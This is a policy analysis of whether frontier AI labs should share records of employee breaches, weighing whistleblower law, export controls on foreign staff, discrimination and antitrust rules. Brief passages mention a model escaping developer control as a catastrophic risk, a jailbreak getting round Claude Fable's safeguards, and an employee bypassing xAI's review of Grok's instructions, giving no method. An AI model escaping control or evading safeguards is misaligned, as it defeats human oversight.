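It isn't known whether another frontier lab has hired any of the three. A lab considering them could read both sides' statements, which is more than it would usually learn about a rival's dismissal. It would still have to judge an accusation whose evidence only OpenAI has seen. A shared record that listed all three under "mishandled sensitive information" would have hidden the difference between sending too much to an approved investigator and opening the wrong email.

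### California's SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train frontier models. All three researchers probably qualified. The protections exclude contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill would have covered, and probably also exclude recruiters and ordinary product engineers.

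SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, for instance by failing to follow its own published safety framework. It also protects the disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something the law lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

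That is a high threshold. The Hugging Face break-in isn't known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so an employee who reported it as a danger would have to argue that it revealed a risk of something much worse.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send updates at least once a month to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

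If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That would help someone like Balesni if his discussions with executives counted as protected reports. But general advocacy for monitorable models might not have been specific enough about a danger to count, and his conversations with people at other companies would not count.

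California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers nearly all employees but requires a suspected violation of law. It also forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for using these rights in a previous job. A lab could therefore break the law by punishing a new researcher for having reported their former employer, a rival lab, to the attorney general. The protection is less clear for an applicant the lab never hires, and it would be hard to prove why a recruiter stopped calling.

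Aschenbrenner could not have used SB 53 because OpenAI fired him before the law existed. Devin Kim could not have used it either. He alleged in June 2026 that xAI had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns with his supervisors. The law now covers concerns raised that way.

### European law and the bill in Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. It protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, former workers and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the rules, but they don't have to show a risk of catastrophe.

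People can report internally or go straight to a public authority. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting tool since November 2025. The directive also protects disclosures to the public, including through the press, if earlier reports got no proper response within the deadline, usually three months. People can go public sooner if the public interest is in imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

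Two kinds of retaliation that the directive prohibits are especially relevant to a shared record: negative employment references, and blacklisting through a formal or informal industry agreement that may prevent someone from finding work in the sector. AI labs would probably break the law if they circulated an entry about a worker in Paris because of a protected report. They would have to show that they had other, justified grounds for the entry.

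The directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it mostly protects people who work there. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but probably can't use the directive to get a job back. Google DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on British law.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who tell federal authorities, Congress or people inside the company about violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, which closely matches the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. Workers who won a retaliation claim could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill does not appear to have become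 law.

None of these laws would clearly have protected Aschenbrenner for sending a draft to three outside researchers, or Korbak for all of his exchanges with METR. Current and former lab employees objected to this kind of gap in a June 2024 letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted a way to report to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. SB 53 has since extended protection to reports about some dangers that aren't illegal in themselves, but not to reports made to an independent organisation.

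### How shared records can serve retaliation

British construction companies have already shown how an industry can misuse a shared file. For years, more than 40 firms paid the Consulting Association, a private body, to check job applicants against a secret index. Britain's data protection regulator seized the index in 2009 and found entries on more than 3,000 people. Many entries concerned trade union activity, and some recorded workers' complaints about safety on building sites. The workers didn't know the files existed, so they couldn't correct them. Several of the companies later apologised and paid compensation to hundreds of people.

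A register of AI breaches could gradually come to include workers who raised concerns, if "breach of trust" were stretched to cover an awkward email to the board. The firms that used the construction index to track union members could also have described it as a way to avoid troublemakers. Nobody has proposed an AI register for tracking union members, and one could be open and properly run, but banks' misuse of brokers' exit reports shows that a regulator's supervision doesn't fully prevent such abuse.

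A record could also give a lab power over people who leave on apparently good terms. OpenAI's exit agreements once gave it similar power. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's handling of safety, refused to sign. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them.

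OpenAI apparently never needed to carry out the threat, because few people would risk most of their savings to test it. A shared record could work the same way. A lab that controlled the wording of an entry might offer a researcher a neutral one for agreeing to stay quiet, and write a damaging one if they refused.

### Testing three safeguards

The simplest protection would be to leave protected disclosures out of the record. This would have helped Aschenbrenner only partly. If the rules protected warnings to a lab's own board, OpenAI could not have listed his memo, but it could still have listed his sending a document outside the company, which it called a leak. The exclusion would have helped even less with the 2026 dismissals. Wang had opened an email, which isn't a disclosure, and OpenAI denied that it had dismissed any of the three for raising concerns.

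Labs could widen the exclusion to cover good-faith exchanges with an evaluator the lab had brought in. That might have protected Korbak, unless he had given METR something that OpenAI had clearly told him to withhold. But the exclusion should cover only the disclosure. Otherwise an engineer who was selling training methods could avoid being listed by sending a safety complaint to the attorney general.

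Independent review before an entry was made would have helped most in both cases. A reviewer could have read Aschenbrenner's document, checked whether the line about timing was already public, and asked how OpenAI had treated colleagues who shared similar drafts. In 2026, a reviewer could have asked OpenAI which of Korbak's messages broke which rule, and asked Balesni's managers what they had approved. Wang's account should be fairly easy to check, since requests to IT and opened emails usually leave a record.

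The reviewer would need access to a lab's secrets and enough independence to rule against the lab. An internal reviewer, like those at nuclear plants, would not reassure someone who thinks the company is punishing them. It would also make sense to use SB 53's burden of proof. If a warning contributed to the dismissal, the lab would have to show convincingly that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

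Review takes time, though, and a thief might start work at a rival before the review is finished. Reviewers would also sometimes fail to reach an answer, as they might with the vanished messages, and should then leave the accusation out of the record. Some people who did leak would go unrecorded, but listing people on suspicion would also mean listing some who had only annoyed their employer.

Penalties for false reports would probably have made the least difference. OpenAI may sincerely believe that all four people broke its rules, and a one-sided report isn't a lie if the employer believes it. California already lets workers claim triple damages when a former employer blocks their next job by misrepresentation, but a phrase like "mishandled sensitive information" is so broad that a court could hardly call it false. Penalties would work better if each entry had to identify the act, its date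 and the rule it allegedly broke. To list Korbak, OpenAI would then have had to state what information he shouldn't have given METR, and it would have risked a penalty if it knew the statement was false.

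## Foreign nationals, export controls and discrimination

A false accusation does more harm to a researcher who needs an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country than to a citizen. Someone who loses a job while on an H-1B, the main American work visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another visa or leave. An independent review of the accusation could easily take longer than that, so the researcher might have to leave the country before it is finished.

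Vetting tends to turn up more about people born abroad, because clearance guidelines treat foreign relatives, property and passports as possible concerns, and immigrants are far more likely to have them. Export law also limits what companies may show some foreign employees, whether or not those employees have ever broken a rule.

### How much of the workforce comes from abroad

Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites MacroPolo, a research group that tracks where AI researchers study and work. MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked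 at American institutions.

Neither source shows how many people a rule about foreign nationals would affect. An American who studied at Oxford counts towards the 70%, and so does someone born in Shanghai who has been a US citizen for 20 years. The labs don't publish their staff's nationalities, but Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals and that all the major labs depend on foreigners.

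### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A researcher can make one by showing controlled code to a colleague who is a foreign person, or by explaining it in conversation.

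Permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else without US citizenship, BIS looks at the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a researcher who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department, which has separate rules for military technology (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR), considers every citizenship a person has held, so the same researcher would also count as Chinese.

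Most AI research involves no controlled technology, partly because export rules exempt published information. But a Just Security article argues that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. A foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help with a chemical weapon might therefore see controlled information, even if no rule restricts the model.

If a foreign employee needs to see export-controlled information, the lab may have to apply for a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials examine for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. Citizens of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences to share military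 technology with them.

The licence requirement depends on nationality, not past conduct, so a Chinese engineer with a clean record may need a licence to see a file, while an American fired by two labs for copying code doesn't.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any other country or to release them to any foreign person, even inside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for all customers. It also stopped its foreign employees from using them.

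Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It said the technique it had reviewed had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. On either account, the foreign staff lost access because of a dispute over how well Anthropic protected its product, not because of anything they had done.

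The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a review, Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The decision covered only those two models, and Insurance Journal (2026) noted that the controls could set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a wider crackdown on foreign talent. These fears had some basis, since according to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, and left the idea out of a June executive order only after companies objected.

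Semafor suggested that applying the same restriction to every lab might make frontier models unprofitable, or even illegal, to develop. Developing them probably wouldn't be illegal, because a lab could apply for licences, but it might need hundreds. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

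In March 2026 the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the conclusion of the memo behind that decision, which cites Anthropic's contract terms and its hostility in the press, not the nationality of its staff. Judge Rita Lin, who also heard xAI's cases, ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation. Anthropic has since lost a related challenge, as Croxton reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). Former security officials have urged the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear that case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security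 Officials Back Anthropic*.

Lin's order also notes that the Pentagon's vetting agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. A facility clearance lets a company take on classified work but doesn't clear its individual employees. Still, the agency apparently didn't think employing many foreigners disqualified the company.

### What a technology control plan involves

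Defence, aerospace and chip companies have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rules for decades. They usually follow a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

Suppose a lab hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa to improve how it trains models. Senior managers would put someone with the authority to refuse access in charge of the plan. That person would work out which projects could involve controlled information. Tests of a model's knowledge of weapons might involve it, but most training research probably wouldn't. The lab would run the tests in a locked room on separate accounts, and screen the researcher before granting any sensitive access. It would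 then teach the researcher and their colleagues what they could not share, and check regularly that the barriers worked. The researcher could probably do nearly all of the job without a licence.

At an aircraft maker, a log of who opened which file shows who could have seen a controlled design. An AI model can produce controlled information on demand, so Just Security recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs could also help settle a dispute about an alleged breach by showing whether a researcher asked for dangerous material or came across it by accident.

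The screening part of the plan would use the three levels of vetting that Just Security proposes. For the middle level, which covers people who use unreleased models, Just Security suggests borrowing an ITAR test of "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The test covers regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might divert technology. People at the top level would also complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the lab would assess them using criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines.

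Contact with a country's "nationals" is a very broad test. Someone who rings their parents in Shanghai every Sunday would meet it, as would someone who secretly draws a salary from a military institute there. Software can flag both but can't reliably identify which is a security concern. Marine Corps Times quotes David Cattler, a former head of the Pentagon's vetting agency, as saying such tools should help human analysts "assess context and intent".

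A control plan isn't enough in every case. A lab doesn't always know in advance whether a model's answer will contain military technology, and it can't expect to get a licence to show any to a Chinese citizen. Just Security therefore suggests that labs may have to keep Chinese citizens off some weapons-related tests, while letting them use the models for other work.

### Whether nationality should count

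Some governments can pressure their citizens abroad, which is one reason to consider nationality. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and a researcher may fear that refusing a request would put their parents in China at risk. Intelligence services also look for people with such ties. In 2017 a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, arranged for a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and later pressed him for details of the company's engine technology. The engineer helped the FBI catch Xu, and an American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022.

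China also recruits scientists openly, through programmes such as Qiming and the earlier Thousand Talents. A column in The Cipher Brief cites a Senate committee's finding that these efforts had extracted American research despite restrictions, though the column promotes AI vetting software. Just Security notes that Beijing has also pursued leading researchers with no ties to China, and a nationality check would miss them.

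Even if nationality were strongly linked to risk, it would be a poor way to pick out individuals. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, 1,000 of them foreign nationals, and a foreign state has recruited one in 500 of the foreign nationals and one in 5,000 of the rest, a tenfold difference. On average, the lab would have 2 spies among its foreign nationals and 0.4 among everyone else. Barring all foreign nationals from sensitive work would stop most of the spying, but 998 of the 1,000 people barred would be innocent.

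Such a ban could also keep the lab from getting useful warnings. If Chinese officials visit a researcher's parents, the researcher ought to tell the security team, which might be able to help. But a researcher who expects to lose access for reporting the visit has a strong reason to keep quiet, and keeping quiet makes them easier to blackmail.

The United States could also lose people it needs. CSET argued in one of its first reports that foreign-born researchers filled a gap in American AI that was likely to persist. Just Security describes China as their main alternative destination. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, similarly argues that a scientist whom the government denies a research grant because of their affiliations still has the idea, and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. This is plausible, but the Federation doesn't support it with measurements.

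Specific foreign ties seem a better basis for decisions than nationality. A secret foreign salary is worth investigating whoever receives it, and a lab can ask about one without assuming anything about where the person was born.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. It also prosecuted academics for allegedly hiding Chinese jobs or funding from their universities and from the agencies that paid for their research.

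In December 2021 the magazine MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China, where American police couldn't arrest them.

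Some of the best-known cases under the initiative collapsed, but several academics pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Marine Corps Times is therefore too sweeping when it summarises the initiative as charging dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropping nearly all the charges.

| Academic | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hid Chinese ties in a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
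| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hid a Chinese university post while working on NASA grants | The jury couldn't agree; a judge acquitted him in September 2021 |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Hid a Chinese university post | A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022; judges had overturned all four by July 2024 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about his part in Thousand Talents and his income from China | A jury convicted him in 2021; he served six months' home confinement |

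These four cases were about disclosure, and none of the men was charged with stealing secrets. A lab that asked staff to list their foreign contacts would likewise need to distinguish, in any record it shared, between someone who forgot to mention an unpaid lectureship and someone who sent training code to Beijing.

Hu lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before his university took him back. Many other scientists lost their jobs without a trial. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, separately questioned universities about 246 scientists' foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of those scientists had lost their jobs.

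The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that he had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave. But publication records showed a growing number of Chinese-born scientists moving from the United States to China. Lieber, who is American-born, also moved to China, taking a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

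### What discrimination law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by national origin, meaning where a person or their ancestors came from. The Supreme Court ruled in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that this ban doesn't in itself cover citizenship. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing, but that protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas.

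| Researcher | Foreign person under BIS rules? | Protected from citizenship discrimination under the Immigration and Nationality Act? | Protected from national-origin discrimination under Title VII? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | Usually | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with asylum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | No | Yes |

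People on work visas may also have a claim under section 1981, an older civil rights law that the federal appeals court covering California has read as protecting non-citizens from discrimination.

Both main laws have narrow exceptions for security. Title VII lets an employer turn someone away if a federal law or executive order imposes a security requirement on the job, such as a clearance, and the person hasn't met it. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets an employer discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Anthropic could cite a government order when it cut off its foreign staff in June, but a lab that decided on its own to keep everyone born in China away from its weights could not. NSPM-11's offer of vetting help probably wouldn't protect such a lab either, because participation is voluntary.

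Employers can also face legal action for applying export rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks had led it to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and had wrongly treated them as ineligible under export law. The department dropped the case in 2025, before any court had decided it.

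A shared record of breaches could disadvantage foreign workers even if it never mentioned nationality. Suppose that foreign and American staff break rules equally often, but a lab monitors the foreign staff more closely and catches half of their breaches, compared with a quarter of the Americans'. Its records would make the foreign staff look twice as likely to break rules, and the next lab couldn't tell why. The first lab could avoid this by monitoring staff equally closely when they have the same access. That policy would also be easier to defend under Title VII, which can require an employer to justify a practice that disproportionately harms people of one national origin, even unintentionally.

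## Ways to make breaches count at the next AI lab

A shared record of breaches could harm foreign staff, whistleblowers and people wrongly accused, so its supporters need to show that it would prevent enough damage to be worth it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Insiders at a frontier lab can do severe harm.
2. Someone who has committed one breach is more likely than a comparable colleague to commit another.
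3. The next lab usually doesn't know about the first breach.
4. If it did know, it would turn the person down or limit their access.
5. The harm prevented would outweigh the cost to workers and to their freedom to change jobs.

### How well the premises hold up

Some insiders can do severe harm because they can copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. Foreign states have reason to recruit them. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, thinks spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries. But a lab can guard against its insiders without knowing their past, for instance by requiring two people to approve any movement of the weights. An old breach would hardly matter if such controls were perfect, but one employee got round xAI's review of Grok's instructions, and no control can make a researcher forget a training method. The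 premise is sound for the few jobs with dangerous access, and much weaker for recruiters and designers.

Studies of financial advisers and police officers suggest that misconduct predicts more misconduct, but there seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers. Theft from a rival may also be a special case, because an engineer who copies one lab's code to get ahead at another has no quarrel with the new employer and might behave well there until the next move. Still, that engineer was willing to get round the kind of controls that every lab relies on. So a deliberate breach at one lab plausibly predicts another at the next, but little evidence suggests that an honest mistake does.

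Labs hear about some dismissals from the press or from friends at other companies, but gossip mostly concerns well-known people and seldom comes with evidence. A lab is much less likely to hear about a junior engineer whom a rival quietly dismissed.

Barret Zoph's moves cast doubt on whether knowing about an alleged breach would change a lab's hiring decision. OpenAI hired him despite Thinking Machines' accusation, and Google hired him after the press had reported it. Police forces and brokerages often hire people with misconduct records too. But Xuechen Li seems to have lost his job at OpenAI because of xAI's complaint. And if a lab knows about a breach but badly wants to hire the person anyway, it can keep them away from the weights for a year.

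The premise about the scheme's harms is the hardest to defend. It would hurt people who are wrongly accused and put pressure on whistleblowers, and even someone whose entry is accurate could be punished for years over something they would never do again. Workers would suffer most of this harm, so the labs running the scheme would have little reason to limit it. Labs might also prevent more harm by spending the same money on better access controls, which don't put anyone's career at risk.

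### An invented example

Nobody knows how many breaches a register would prevent, but made-up numbers can show what the answer depends on. Suppose labs add 60 entries a year, 10% are wrong, and 15% of the people rightly listed would commit another breach at their next lab. Suppose also that no lab gives a listed person sensitive access.

Six people a year would then lose that access because of a false entry. Of the 54 people correctly listed, the register would stop about 8 from committing another breach. The other 46 would lose access even though they would not have committed another one.

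| Change to the example | People wrongly marked | Breaches prevented | Wrongly marked per breach prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 entries a year | 2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 200 entries a year | 20 | 27 | 0.7 |
| 3% of entries wrong | 1.8 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| 30% of entries wrong | 18 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 5% would reoffend | 6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 30% would reoffend | 6 | 16.2 | 0.4 |

If *e* is the share of entries that are wrong and *r* is the share of rightly listed people who would reoffend, the register wrongly marks *e* / ((1 − *e*) × *r*) people for each breach it prevents, however many entries it has. With a 15% reoffending rate, wrongly marked people outnumber prevented breaches once more than about 13% of entries are wrong.

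Eight prevented breaches is probably too high an estimate, because labs would hire other people for those jobs and some of them would commit breaches too. If 5% of the replacements did, and the people wrongly listed were no riskier than that, the register would prevent about 5 breaches, which is fewer than the number of people it wrongly listed. In Florida, the gap between rehired police officers and comparable colleagues was about 8 percentage points. With the same gap here, the register would prevent about 4 breaches.

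The comparison also depends on what kind of breach the register prevents. Preventing one theft of model weights might justify six unfair rejections, but preventing eight misdirected emails would not justify one. A narrower register could focus on more serious breaches and wrongly mark fewer people for each breach it prevents. Suppose it listed only deliberate breaches that an independent reviewer had confirmed. If it had 20 entries a year, 5% of them were wrong, and 30% of the people rightly listed would otherwise reoffend, it would prevent about 6 breaches for each person wrongly marked.

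These sums leave out people the register deters from committing a breach and people it deters from reporting a danger. They also leave out similar damage that a listed person could do at a company outside the scheme.

### Five designs and four cases

Labs could leave things as they are, or they could ask every candidate a standard question about past breaches and get consent to a full reference. A law could make former employers disclose specified types of breach, as British financial firms must. An independent body could certify who is eligible for sensitive access at any lab. Or the government could require a security clearance for the few people who can move model weights.

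Four invented cases show how these designs differ:

- **Proven theft:** an engineer admits in writing to copying training code for a rival. The lab dismisses the engineer but doesn't sue.
- **Honest mistake:** a researcher emails a restricted document to the wrong address and reports it within the hour.
- **Disputed dismissal:** a lab dismisses a safety researcher for mishandling information, and the researcher says the real reason was criticism of the lab.
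- **Resignation during an inquiry:** a systems administrator resigns the day after the lab starts investigating unusual downloads.

| Design | Proven theft | Honest mistake | Disputed dismissal | Resignation during an inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Next lab probably learns nothing | No effect | Next lab relies on the press and gossip | Next lab sees only job title and dates |
| Standard question and consent | Engineer must admit it or lie | No effect if the question covers only deliberate acts | Next lab can hear both sides but must judge for itself | Administrator must disclose the inquiry if the question covers it |
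| Compulsory reference | Next lab learns what happened | Outside the definition | Next lab gets a specific accusation and the reply | Old lab reports an open inquiry and later corrects it |
| Independent certification | Body withdraws eligibility | Probably no effect | Body examines the evidence and decides | Body can continue the inquiry |
| Government clearance | Government probably refuses or revokes it | Probably no effect | Agency decides; courts rarely review the merits | Case usually stops until another employer sponsors the person |

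Doing nothing puts no new burden on innocent people, and convictions and lawsuits already show up in background checks. But it does little about a thief whom nobody sues or an administrator who resigns early enough to avoid a record.

The easiest change is to ask candidates a standard question, which needs no new law. A lab might ask whether, in the past six years, an employer found that they had deliberately copied, leaked or altered protected material, or was investigating them for it when they left. A candidate who lied could later lose the job. The candidate's consent can also release the old lab from a promise to disclose only dates of employment. In California, answering a request is also legally safer for the old lab than volunteering a warning. But the old lab can still refuse to answer, and a candidate with a vindictive former manager may have an honest reason to withhold consent.

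A compulsory reference would prevent the old lab from staying silent. Much would depend on how the law defined a breach. If it covered only deliberate copying, disclosure or tampering, the reference would not mention the misdirected email. In the disputed dismissal, the lab would have to state the act, the date and the rule, and attach the researcher's reply. References would have to leave out protected disclosures altogether. The administrator's resignation is harder to handle, because someone who has left may refuse an interview and the inquiry may never reach an answer. The law would need to set a date after which a reference could no longer include an unproven suspicion.

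An independent body could hear both sides of a dispute, examine secret evidence, and tell the next lab only whether the person was eligible for sensitive work. If it really were independent, this would be the fairest way to handle a disputed dismissal. Its mistakes would also do the most damage, because a person it refused would lose sensitive work at every lab, whereas a lab that reads a critical reference can still hire the researcher.

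The certifying body would probably depend on the labs for money and evidence. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. A body that OpenAI helped to run would struggle to persuade the three safety researchers that it had judged their cases fairly.

A government clearance would affect the fewest people and draw on federal records that no lab can search. It would suit a case involving a foreign intelligence service. But clearances are slow, and the government normally grants them only to US citizens. They also cover only classified work, so the government would have to classify the weights or create a new kind of eligibility. If every lab then required the clearance or new eligibility for the same jobs, the administrator who resigned could not escape the inquiry by taking a similar job at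 a rival.

The compulsory reference deals with the four cases best, because it gives the next lab specific facts and still lets the lab decide. The standard question would achieve less but could start almost immediately.

### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on and share

Labs compete for the same researchers, so American antitrust law limits what they may agree about hiring and what they may tell each other about staff. The DOJ and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) warn that an agreement between competing employers not to hire each other's workers can be a crime. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing, cause actual harm or rule out hiring completely. The same applies to an agreement to ask another company's permission before trying to hire its employee.

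Labs therefore couldn't safely agree to reject everyone on a list. They could agree to ask for references, as long as the old employer can't veto the hire and each lab decides for itself how to respond to what it learns. A shared rule that gives only certified people sensitive access would be riskier, because it would limit whom every lab could hire for the same jobs.

The law on exchanging information is less clear. Under the guidelines, sharing competitively sensitive information about employment, such as pay, benefits and contract terms, may be illegal if it harms competition or is likely to, even unintentionally. A dated description of how someone copied files contains none of these. But a system that showed the old lab which rival was about to hire its researcher could help the old lab make a counter-offer or pressure the rival not to hire them.

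Using an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk. The guidelines cite a settlement with poultry companies that had allegedly exchanged wage information both directly and through a consulting firm. In 2023 the agencies withdrew the guidance that defined "safe harbours", conditions under which they would normally leave an exchange alone, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Employment Law Guidelines* (2025).

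Labs have a possible defence. Under a footnote in the guidelines, a hiring restriction may need fuller analysis if it is subordinate to a wider collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. Labs could argue that a joint security programme needs to keep proven thieves away from model weights, though no court is known to have considered that argument for AI labs. A law requiring references would be much safer legally, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement among themselves.

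The guidelines don't have the force of law, and the FTC's two Republican members dissented when the agency adopted them. The law firm WSGR reported in January 2026 that the agencies had not formally withdrawn them, but advised companies to watch what the agencies do. The agencies have continued to investigate no-hire agreements. In April 2025, a jury convicted a home-care staffing executive of leading a conspiracy to hold down clinicians' pay, and he received a 40-month sentence.

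European competition authorities also act against no-poach agreements. Slovakia's penalised a trade association whose code of ethics forbade members to poach each other's employees, so a hiring rule could be unlawful even if a lab calls it "ethical".

### When a shared database becomes a consumer reporting agency

The Fair Credit Reporting Act would probably treat a shared register as a consumer reporting agency. Besides notice to the candidate and the candidate's consent, the Act would then require the body running the register to have reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". That body would also have to show people their files on request, normally investigate disputed entries within 30 days, and correct or delete any it couldn't verify.

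Labs that supplied entries would be barred from reporting anything they knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, was inaccurate. They would also have to investigate disputes that the body passed to them.

These duties would do little to keep a proven theft out of the database, because the body could verify the theft from the written admission. If a researcher disputed a dismissal, the body could confirm the dismissal and the rule the lab had cited, but it might not be able to tell whether the accusation was true, especially if the lab kept its evidence secret. The safest course would then be to remove the accusation, because someone who lost a job through a careless error could sue for their losses, and deliberate or reckless violations can also lead to punitive damages.

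A fair register would need most of these protections even if the law didn't require them. The right to see the file poses a problem because a spy could use it too, so the body would have to write entries that identified the breach without including sensitive details.

Direct references from one employer to another avoid most of these duties. An industry body could therefore write the standard questions, set deadlines and check that labs answered, without keeping records about individuals. A certifying body would find the Act harder to avoid, because its decisions would be judgements about people's character that it regularly supplied to employers.

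### Industry bodies and pledges that could host a scheme

The Frontier Model Forum already has a system for sharing sensitive information between labs. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, and the Forum designed procedures to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

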